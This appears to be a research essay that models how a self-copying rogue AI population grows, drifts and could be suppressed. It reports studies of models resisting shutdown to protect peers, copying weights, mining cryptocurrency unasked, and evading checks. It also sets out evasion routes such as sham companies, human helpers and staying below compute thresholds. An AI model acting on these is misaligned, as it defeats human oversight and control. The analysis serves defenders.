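Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for it in *Technical Report* (2025) with a simulated investment fund. All their agents tended to drift when a task was long and messages pushed them towards another goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They told each agent to maximise profit, then sent it messages about the fund's environmental harm during thirty rounds of trading. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly.

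The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that had drifted from its goal under GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue, nearly all the models recovered, so how much drift a successor inherits depends heavily on the task.

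Notes passed from one generation of copies to the next, like those that helped copies set themselves up in Anthropic's tests, could also carry a predecessor's mistaken idea of what the copies are supposed to do. A population could pass on only the technical parts, but some copy would have to decide which parts those are, and that copy may already have drifted.

Suppose 5% of the copies drift each week, and that a drifted copy keeps its machine but stops copying itself and does nothing else for the population. The illustrative AI population, with a growth rate of 1 a week, a removal rate of 0.7 and a ceiling of 1,000, would then settle at 250 instead of 300, and about 17 of the 250 would have drifted. The effect is modest partly because defenders remove the average copy after ten days, so a copy that doesn't inherit the problem has little time to develop it.

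Drift can also help a rogue population. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the lessons it learned. With those lessons in its memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. Refusals stopped many of the runs in Palisade's replication tests, so if they weaken like this, the population grows faster. Further training had a similar effect on two small Qwen models, which became steadily less safe over 200 steps of training on coding tasks they had generated themselves.

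Police have to persuade or frighten a captured militant into informing, but a defender who seizes a machine running a copy can rewrite the copy's instructions and leave its passwords and contacts in place. Menon and colleagues tested something similar. After fifteen rounds of profit-seeking, they replaced the agent's original instructions with the opposite goal and left the rest of its history alone. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. So although outside pressure hardly moved GPT-5.1, anyone who could edit its instructions could easily turn it. I expect this would be the most practical way to create an informer among copies, though nobody seems to have tried it on a real population.

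Some evidence suggests that copies would protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests in which eight leading models learned of their past interactions with another model and then acted to protect it without being told to. Some disabled shutdown processes or copied weights elsewhere. The behaviour was stronger when the other model had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99%, but it also occurred when the other model had not been. These results don't show how a copy would behave if a defender had changed its goal, but they make it less likely that copies would be indifferent to one another.

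### Rival lineages

Copies that diverge over time, or that different people launch with different aims, become separate lineages that compete for the same machines. Under the logistic equation, this competition weakens the population as a whole less than we might expect from the way feuds weaken cartels.

Once an established lineage has settled, a fraction h₁/r₁ of the ceiling is free, where r₁ is its growth rate and h₁ its removal rate. A newcomer with rates r₂ and h₂ then grows at:

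r₂ × h₁/r₁ − h₂

This is positive only if h₂/r₂ is smaller than h₁/r₁, in which case the newcomer gradually replaces the established lineage. Suppose a variant copies itself more cautiously than the illustrative population, growing at 0.8 a week instead of 1, but is harder to find, so its removal rate is 0.4 instead of 0.7. It takes over and settles at 500 copies, which leaves the defender with more copies to deal with than before. Competition for machines therefore favours the lineage that current removal methods are least effective against.

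Open conflict would help the defender more, because each successful attack on a rival adds to the removal rate. Mirai shut down competing malware on the devices it infected, and in 2021 Mexico's cartels lost more members to one another than to arrest. It is unknown whether AI lineages would fight, but a copy that takes over a rival's machine gets a suitable processor without searching for one, which is a strong incentive when searching takes up most of the time between copies.

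### One flaw in every copy

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop. Farmers were growing many hybrids, but more than four-fifths of the crop had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus. Breeders used it because it made the plants male-sterile, which saved the work of removing tassels by hand. It also made them vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus, and variety in the rest of their genes gave little protection.

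Copies of one model are more uniform than those hybrids were, and defenders nearly always have the weights. If the model is open, anyone can download it, and if someone stole it from a company, the company still has the original. Unlike police dealing with human militants, defenders can run a duplicate thousands of times, test which lures work on it, and calculate how each change to a message alters its response.

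A population that has trained its own weights further would be harder to study in this way, until defenders captured one copy.

A persuasive message is one possible weapon. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about requests that might be unsafe. Another model then argued against their answers for ten rounds, and the researchers asked again. They also checked whether the models would act differently, for instance by choosing another tool for a task. These are the results when the persuader relied on facts and evidence:

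| Model | Changed its stated view | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% |

These rates are high, but changing one's mind about a dilemma is much less drastic than abandoning the goal of a whole population. Actions changed more as the conversation went on, so a defender would have to hold a long conversation with a copy. Reading had a smaller effect. After models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, between 9% and 26% of their actions changed.

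Identical weights don't guarantee identical results either. Menon and colleagues saw large differences between runs of the same model, apparently caused by small changes in context. Copies in the same situation are equally likely to fall for a message, but their situations differ. A bug in the software that loads the weights would be a more dependable target than the model's opinions, if every copy used that software.

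Uniform behaviour can also make copies easier to detect. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had been using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Agents built on the same model will probably find the same trick in many places, so searchers who discover one case know what to look for elsewhere. The case also suggests that detection can be slow, since thousands of agents had gathered before the story came out.

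Shared flaws matter most because they let defenders remove many copies at once. Suppose that once a quarter defenders find a flaw that lets them delete 90% of the illustrative population, in addition to the usual removals. Once the population settles into a repeating cycle, it ends each quarter where it began, so average additions per member must equal average losses per member. The quarterly deletions therefore have the same average effect as an extra removal rate of ln(10)/13, or about 0.18 a week, and the average population falls from 300 to 123. If the copies were divided equally among ten unrelated models, and each flaw affected only one model, each deletion would remove 9% of the total and the average would stay above 290.

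A flaw may also remain exploitable. Rat populations become resistant to poison because a few rats already resist it and survive to breed. Identical copies have no such minority, and a stored copy has the same flaw whenever someone starts it.

### How much variety copies can have

A population of AI copies can make itself less uniform by giving them different instructions, tools or weights. This can take minutes, whereas plant breeders needed new seed to diversify a crop.

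Varying the instructions is the easiest option, and it has some effect. GPT-5-mini recovered from inherited drift when its instructions explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, but struggled when they left this out. Other models hardly responded to the change. As with the corn hybrids, varying one part of the system does little to protect against a flaw in a part that every copy shares.

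New tools also bring risks. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents that looked for useful software online failed to recognise and reject malicious tools nearly 93% of the time. A defender could publish tools that appeal to rogue copies and report the location of whoever installs them. Copies could avoid this trap by writing all their own tools, but when agents in the same study made and reused tools, the results had potential security holes in more than 76% of cases.

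Changing the model offers the best protection. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of persuasion changed GPT-5's actions more than twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B's. But Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counts only 16 notable open releases. Many of those are too big for the machines a rogue population could get. Notes on installing one model may be little use for another, so growth would slow at first. Above all, a population of ten different models would lose the shared dispositions that made vetting seem unnecessary.

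### Skills that stop improving

A militant group that loses its only forger can't forge papers until someone else learns how, whereas an AI population keeps every skill as long as one copy of its weights survives. But those weights never improve, while the companies and governments hunting the copies keep buying newer models.

A population can try to improve itself by rewriting its working methods or training further. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that agents that do this tend to lose earlier abilities while learning new ones. In one experiment, GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrote an agent's procedure for customer-service work after the agent failed on hard cases. It kept adding checks until the procedure rejected valid actions, and the final version solved 41.8% of simple cases. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 preserve the features that had made the original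 procedure work, the resulting procedure solved 52.8% of the simple cases and more of the hard ones.

So this kind of forgetting is partly avoidable. Unlike a militant group, an AI population can also remedy it by keeping a copy of the earlier version and going back to it.

Switching to better weights is easier than training, because AI developers regularly publish new ones. How much this helps depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

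Other measures are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, as of October, for hacking, which matters more to a population that steals its machines. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

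The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the lag could reach nine months, because Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, were losing access to rented Nvidia processors. American companies had also made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, a population that always ran the best open model, four to seven months behind its opponents' best models, would face models that could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A population that never upgraded would fall behind by a factor of about six after a year, on top of any gap at the start.

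The same figures limit the value of stolen weights. If a closed model escaped on the day of its release, its copies would be ahead of every open model only until the open models caught up, probably within three to seven months. After that, anyone could download an equally good model. In Ånestrand's rogue replication scenario, by contrast, a much stronger model leaks in early 2027 and quickly replaces most of the existing rogue copies.

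### What an upgrade costs

Open models are free to download, but running them costs money. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 processors. In Mozilla's comparison of open models by hardware needs, the best one that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score on an index of general ability, and the best one for a single processor was 23 points below. A population spread across single machines is therefore much further behind than the headline gap.

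Small models are improving quickly, though. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Mozilla's chart gives the best single-processor model a score of only 40, but a 27-billion-parameter model fits on one data-centre processor, so Mozilla may have left out Qwen 3.8 27B. The model has as many parameters as the Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test, so copies of the older model could switch to it without finding new machines. At one gigabit a second, the download would take about seven minutes.

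The bigger problem with upgrading is that the new copies have the old population's notes and passwords but another company's training, so they may refuse the work or interpret the goal differently. Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment is again the closest test, and its outcome varied a great deal between models. Refusals are easier to overcome. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but that the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Checking that a new model will keep pursuing the population's goal for months is much harder, and amounts to vetting.

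A population doesn't need the newest model to attack computers whose owners are slow to patch. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks for six Firefox releases from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000, a little over three weeks' running costs for one copy in the earlier budget. Ageing skills therefore raise the removal rate most where defenders use new models both to search for copies and to close flaws quickly.

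Newer models also reduce what each copy is worth, because lawful competitors upgrade as well. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the AI Security Institute paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. The price a copy could charge for such work would have collapsed. In the earlier budget, a copy that costs $300 a week to run and earns $600 can finance a doubling every ten days. If the price of its work halved and it found nothing better to sell, each copy would only break even, and the population would stop growing even if no copies were removed.

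## Suppressing a population that can be copied again

According to Premise 5, steady removals cannot hold an AI population down. The usual argument for it is that a deleted copy can start again elsewhere, but this requires a suitable machine that the copy can get into and keep. Defenders can cut off access to those machines as well as delete copies, and the two have very different effects.

### Removing copies and removing places

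Under steady removals, the illustrative AI population settles at 300 copies out of a possible 1,000. If defenders delete 90% of them in one night and then return to their usual removals, the 30 survivors become 150 in about seven weeks and 270 in about fifteen. If defenders instead close 90% of the places, the maximum falls to 100 and the population again drops to 30, but it stays there until new places open.

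Closing 900 places means finding vulnerable machines that no copy has reached yet. Defenders can more easily close each machine when they delete the copy on it, by patching the flaw or returning the machine to an owner who secures it. If copies search at random, their growth depends on how many of the original 1,000 machines are still open and empty. At the same removal rate, the 300 copies then fall to one in about 14 weeks, when defenders have closed about 765 machines. The other 235 are still vulnerable, but the copies find them too slowly to replace their losses. Epidemics likewise end before everyone has caught the disease if people who recover become immune. If defenders closed no machines, they would have to delete 210 copies a week indefinitely.

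New machines can keep the population from dying out. If 70 with the same flaw came online every week, the population would level off at about 100.

Patching also does nothing about rented machines. When a cloud company closes a rogue account, the processors become available to rent again, and the next account to rent them may belong to another copy. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, says that once an AI is paying for its own hardware, or using somebody else's unnoticed, "there's no one to turn you off". The cloud company could still turn off an AI that rents from it, but only if it knew the customer was a rogue AI. Keeping copies off rented machines therefore requires some check on who is renting.

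| Measure | Growth rate (r) | Ceiling (K) | Removal rate (h) | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the copy | No change | No change | Rises | Another copy finds the machine, perhaps within days |
| Delete the copy and patch the machine | Falls if copies search at random | Falls by one | Rises | A new flaw, or new vulnerable machines |
| Close a payment route | Falls until copies find another | Falls to what the remaining money can rent | Rises when rent is due | A new wallet, account or middleman |
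| Check cloud customers' identities | Falls, because each rental takes longer and costs more | Falls by the capacity of the sellers that check | Rises if one false identity exposes several accounts | A seller that doesn't check, or a person who rents for the copies |

Closing a payment route can stop many copies at once, since one wallet may pay for hundreds of machines. A population can protect itself by spreading its money over many accounts, but it has to open each one.

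Identity checks can work even if copies sometimes get past them, because they make each new copy more expensive. In the earlier budget, a copy earned $900 a week, cost $300 a week to run and took $600 to start, so it could pay for one new copy a week. If stricter checks raised the start-up cost to $1,200, each copy could pay for only 0.5 new copies a week. A removal rate of 0.7 per copy per week would then eliminate the population.

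### When the last copies are harder to find

These examples assume that each copy faces the same risk of removal however few are left. In Kress and Szechtman's model of insurgency, the outcome depended on whether intelligence got worse as the insurgents became fewer. Their equation needs two changes to fit AI copies. Shutting down an innocent machine doesn't anger anyone into becoming a copy, so recruitment through grievance drops out, and logistic growth takes its place:

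dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K) − gG(m + (1 − m)I/P)

I is the number of running copies, hidden among P machines that defenders search. G is the defensive effort, such as the number of investigators, and g is its effectiveness, the number of machines each investigator shuts down per week. The quality of detection, m, is the share of shutdowns correctly aimed at copies, and the remaining shutdowns hit machines at random.

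In one example, the growth rate is 1 a week, the ceiling is 1,000 copies, and defenders shut down 1,000 of a million machines each week. If m is 20%, they remove 200 copies a week through good detection and less than one by luck. A small population adds about rI copies a week and loses about gGm, so it dies out if I is below roughly gGm/r, which is 200 here. Crowding slows growth and raises the exact tipping point to 276, as in the earlier example of a fixed quota of 200 removals a week.

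Unlike in the original model, mistakes here create no new members, so more effort always helps. But more effort also harms people whose machines are shut down by mistake, which the equation leaves out. At an m of 20%, defenders wrongly shut down 800 machines every week, and the owners may not put up with that for long.

A constant m is unrealistic when few copies remain, because defenders can't find 200 copies a week if there are only 50. If m is instead I/5,000, it is 20% when there are 1,000 copies and 2% when there are 100, and each copy faces a removal rate of about 0.2 a week at any population size. The tipping point then disappears, and the population returns to about 800 after any setback that leaves survivors.

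More generally, let b be the amount by which m rises with each additional copy when copies are scarce. The population dies out only if:

gG(b + 1/P) > r

The left side is the removal rate per copy, which must exceed the copying rate. If b is 1/5,000, defenders would have to shut down about 5,000 machines a week instead of 1,000.

In the worst case, the last copies leave no traces, so b is zero and defenders can only search at random. They have to examine every machine more than once a week on average. That is hopeless for a million privately owned computers, but a cloud company could inspect its own servers automatically every day. Any copy that the inspection could recognise would have a removal rate of 7 a week.

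Some inspection of this kind already works. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught ROME, an agent that had, without being told to, started mining cryptocurrency on processors meant for its training. The firewall detected traffic that looked like mining and attempts to probe the internal network, so it worked without identifying an AI as the source. A copy that only wrote software for paying customers would produce neither signal.

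Early warning is most useful while a rogue AI population is still small, but that is also when it is hardest to get. The warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) runs from 0 to 5 and rises as incidents become more frequent and harmful. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the AI remain. A scale based on accumulated incidents will tend to rise only after a population has grown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose seven warning signs, and one of them, unauthorised acquisition of resources, could appear earlier, when a system first tries to get a machine. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track compute and consider making companies report incidents, which would help defenders notice this sign.

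### One surviving file

With no removals, the illustrative AI population would grow from one member to half its ceiling in seven weeks, while the militants would take nearly 14 years. This difference in speed is one reason a surviving file matters more than a surviving militant.

In both illustrative populations, defenders remove members at 70% of the rate at which a small population adds them. In the simplest model of chance extinction, a single surviving person or running copy then has a 30% chance of founding a lasting population. A lone militant who fails is dead or in prison, but when a running copy fails, somebody can start it again from a stored copy. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%.

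This matters less if defenders can keep the removal rate above the growth rate. At an h of 1.2 a week and an r of 1, each restart produces an average of six running copies in total, including the first, before the line dies out. With one restart a week, about five copies would be running on average, so defenders would have very little to contain, though they could never declare the threat over.

If the weights are public, hunting for the files is pointless, so restricting the machines is the only option left.

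### Can anyone close access to compute?

Researchers disagree about how far governments could suppress such a population. Some think paying for compute is the easiest step to stop. They argue that crime is hard to prevent, but governments can regulate the businesses that rent out processors, and copies become easier to detect as they do more work.

Others think there are too many sellers. Copies could pay people to buy gaming cards in shops, take deliveries through middlemen or set up sham AI companies. They could keep the machines in ordinary offices or with firms that rent out space and power and ask few questions. If hundreds of separate groups of copies each arranged their own security, catching one would reveal little about the others. Strict rules in the United States and allied countries might also encourage other countries to attract business with looser ones. One participant in this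 debate had rented three servers, each with eight H100 processors, without an identity check.

Even very large models might not need a specialised data centre. By one rough estimate, a ten-terabyte model could run on twenty servers, each with eight H100s, with ordinary connections between them, using 20% to 25% of their computing power. But at $3 an hour for each H100, one copy would cost $480 an hour. A population of these copies would be expensive, and its suppliers would have good reason to find out who was paying.

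Both sides give the defender some hope of keeping a rogue population small. Those who think compute is impossible to lock down accept that the world could keep rogue copies away from most of the supply and limit how large the population gets. They doubt that anyone could shut down every copy, but degradation doesn't require that.

The methods of avoiding checks also have drawbacks. A population that buys its processors grows slowly, doubling about every 18 months in the earlier example. That is a growth rate of 0.46 a year, so defenders could shrink it if they found the average hidden machine within about two years, which is roughly as long as police have to catch members of the illustrative militant group.

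A rogue AI population that pays people to rent or buy machines has to recruit, even though it can copy itself. These helpers may want more money, steal the hardware or talk to the police. They need no long training and each could rent machines for a hundred copies, so the need for helpers limits the population's growth less than a shortage of bomb-makers limits an armed group's. But if police arrest one helper, all hundred copies may lose their machines. I think this risk to the population is the best argument for identity checks, even if a determined customer can always find someone to pass them.

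Experience with export controls supports one of the sceptics' points, that demand moves elsewhere. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so those companies rented them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand for the chips plummeted in China, it rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers. Chinese companies have far more money than any known AI agent and can sign contracts in their own names, so a rogue population would probably find it harder to move.

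### Identity checks in 2026

Governments tightened access to compute in 2026, mainly to keep it from China. In January, the United States set conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to Chinese buyers. According to the Federal Register (2026), the buyers had to screen their customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A much broader American rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre starts using them this way. Exporters must keep records of how the centre checks its customers. Jones Day's *United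 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign, and that existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so it takes roughly 750 of them to reach the threshold, enough to run 750 copies of a small model or about 45 of a trillion-parameter one. A rogue population could stay well below the threshold by renting a few machines in each of many places. It could also pose as a company from a country that the rule doesn't target.

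The rule could still help indirectly, because a data centre that has a system for finding out who owns its customers can also use it to look for sham companies. But the rule's legal basis is unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to widen its authority.

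Suppliers also restricted access. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. This limit doesn't help an operator determine whether a particular customer is human. Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or other official identification, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. This controls access to Anthropic's own models, so it can't affect a copy that carries its own weights.

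An American proposal from January 2024 came closer to what defenders would need. It would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, partly to prevent malicious use of AI. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted. SC Magazine's *Stronger foreign cyberattack defenses for cloud services sought* reported at the time that Microsoft had supported identity checks for providers of AI infrastructure, so at least part of the industry favored them. But because the proposal covered only foreign customers, a sham company registered in the United States would have escaped it.

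The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against broad identity requirements. It says regulators can't easily separate risky computer-security work from routine work, so honest firms might leave the field to avoid scrutiny. It also recommends that governments try heavier penalties, better enforcement and stronger security first. Penalties would do little to deter a copy, although they could deter its human helpers. The objection about routine work is stronger, but it mainly concerns checks on what customers do with AI. A company that rents out a whole server can ask who its customer is without reading their work.

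The main step against AI copies running on stolen machines was an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) describes the order's plan for a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Faster patching would reduce the number of copies that could run on stolen machines, provided that owners install the patches.

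### RAND's extreme options

If ordinary measures failed, governments might consider much more drastic ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. The study assumes an AI that is spreading worldwide and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government.

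The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. This would destroy both the AI copies and the computers they could run on. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, which might protect data centres, the main targets. The pulse could also cripple the power grid and provoke nuclear retaliation.

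The second is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to disable the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's root servers are headquartered there. However, stored records would keep many addresses working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links.

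Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. In the logistic equation, a shutdown cuts r but does not raise h. If it stopped all copying and defenders' removal rate stayed at 0.7 a week, 300 copies would fall to one in about eight weeks. But defenders also use the internet to find copies and coordinate their work. If their removal rate fell to 0.1 a week, the same decline would take more than a year. Few countries could stay offline that long.

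The third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power, which lowers K. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue copies, which raises h. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather machines wherever it could. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but speculative. The hunter might also escape control.

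The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network. Degradation would rely on these measures, so the poor prospects of the global options are weak evidence about whether it could work.

RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise with a total of 50 participants, including current and former officials. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

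Uncertainty about the attacker's identity caused the most trouble in the first round. Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and it would be very hard to do both. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. During a week of hesitation, the illustrative population would grow 2.7-fold if it had plenty of room and no copies were removed.

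Participants in every run wanted to shut down selected machines, but they doubted that the government knew which ones to choose or could coordinate with the companies that ran them. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That opinion partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had spread through the world's digital systems before anyone identified them. The problems with choosing machines and coordinating with companies are more informative, because a government would also face them with a small population. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted several things ready in advance, including a plan for targeted shutdowns, a way to analyse captured models quickly and a back channel to China.

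### When degradation would work

Modest measures can reinforce each other, so defenders don't need a single one that works perfectly. Suppose that identity checks and patching close half the places open to the illustrative population, lowering its ceiling to 500, and cut its growth rate by a quarter, to 0.75 a week. With the removal rate still at 0.7, the population drops from 300 copies to 33.

The same measures do far less if defenders rarely find copies. At a removal rate of 0.1 a week, they would reduce the population only from 900 to 433. Degradation is therefore most promising when removals already nearly match growth. That is more likely if most copies run on rented or valuable machines, where a cloud company or an attentive owner can shut them down quickly, than if they are spread over neglected computers. Neglected computers, however, provide little computing power.

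Defenders would also have to keep making machines unavailable to copies. If the number of machines that can hold a copy doubles every year, growth will cancel a one-time halving of the maximum population within a year.

A safe haven would be a bigger problem. If a government sheltered the copies or refused to act against them, defenders elsewhere could neither remove those copies nor close the places where they ran. If the haven sent out ten copies a week to countries where removals outpaced copying by 1.2 to 1, those countries would still have about 50 running copies in total. The population inside the haven could keep growing until it ran out of machines.

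Finally, suppression helps only if a small population is less dangerous than a large one. This is a reasonable assumption for fraud or spam, since 33 copies can defraud fewer people than 300, but it fails for any attack that one copy could carry out alone. Keeping the population at 33 would offer little protection against such an attack, and defenders would need to prevent the attack itself.
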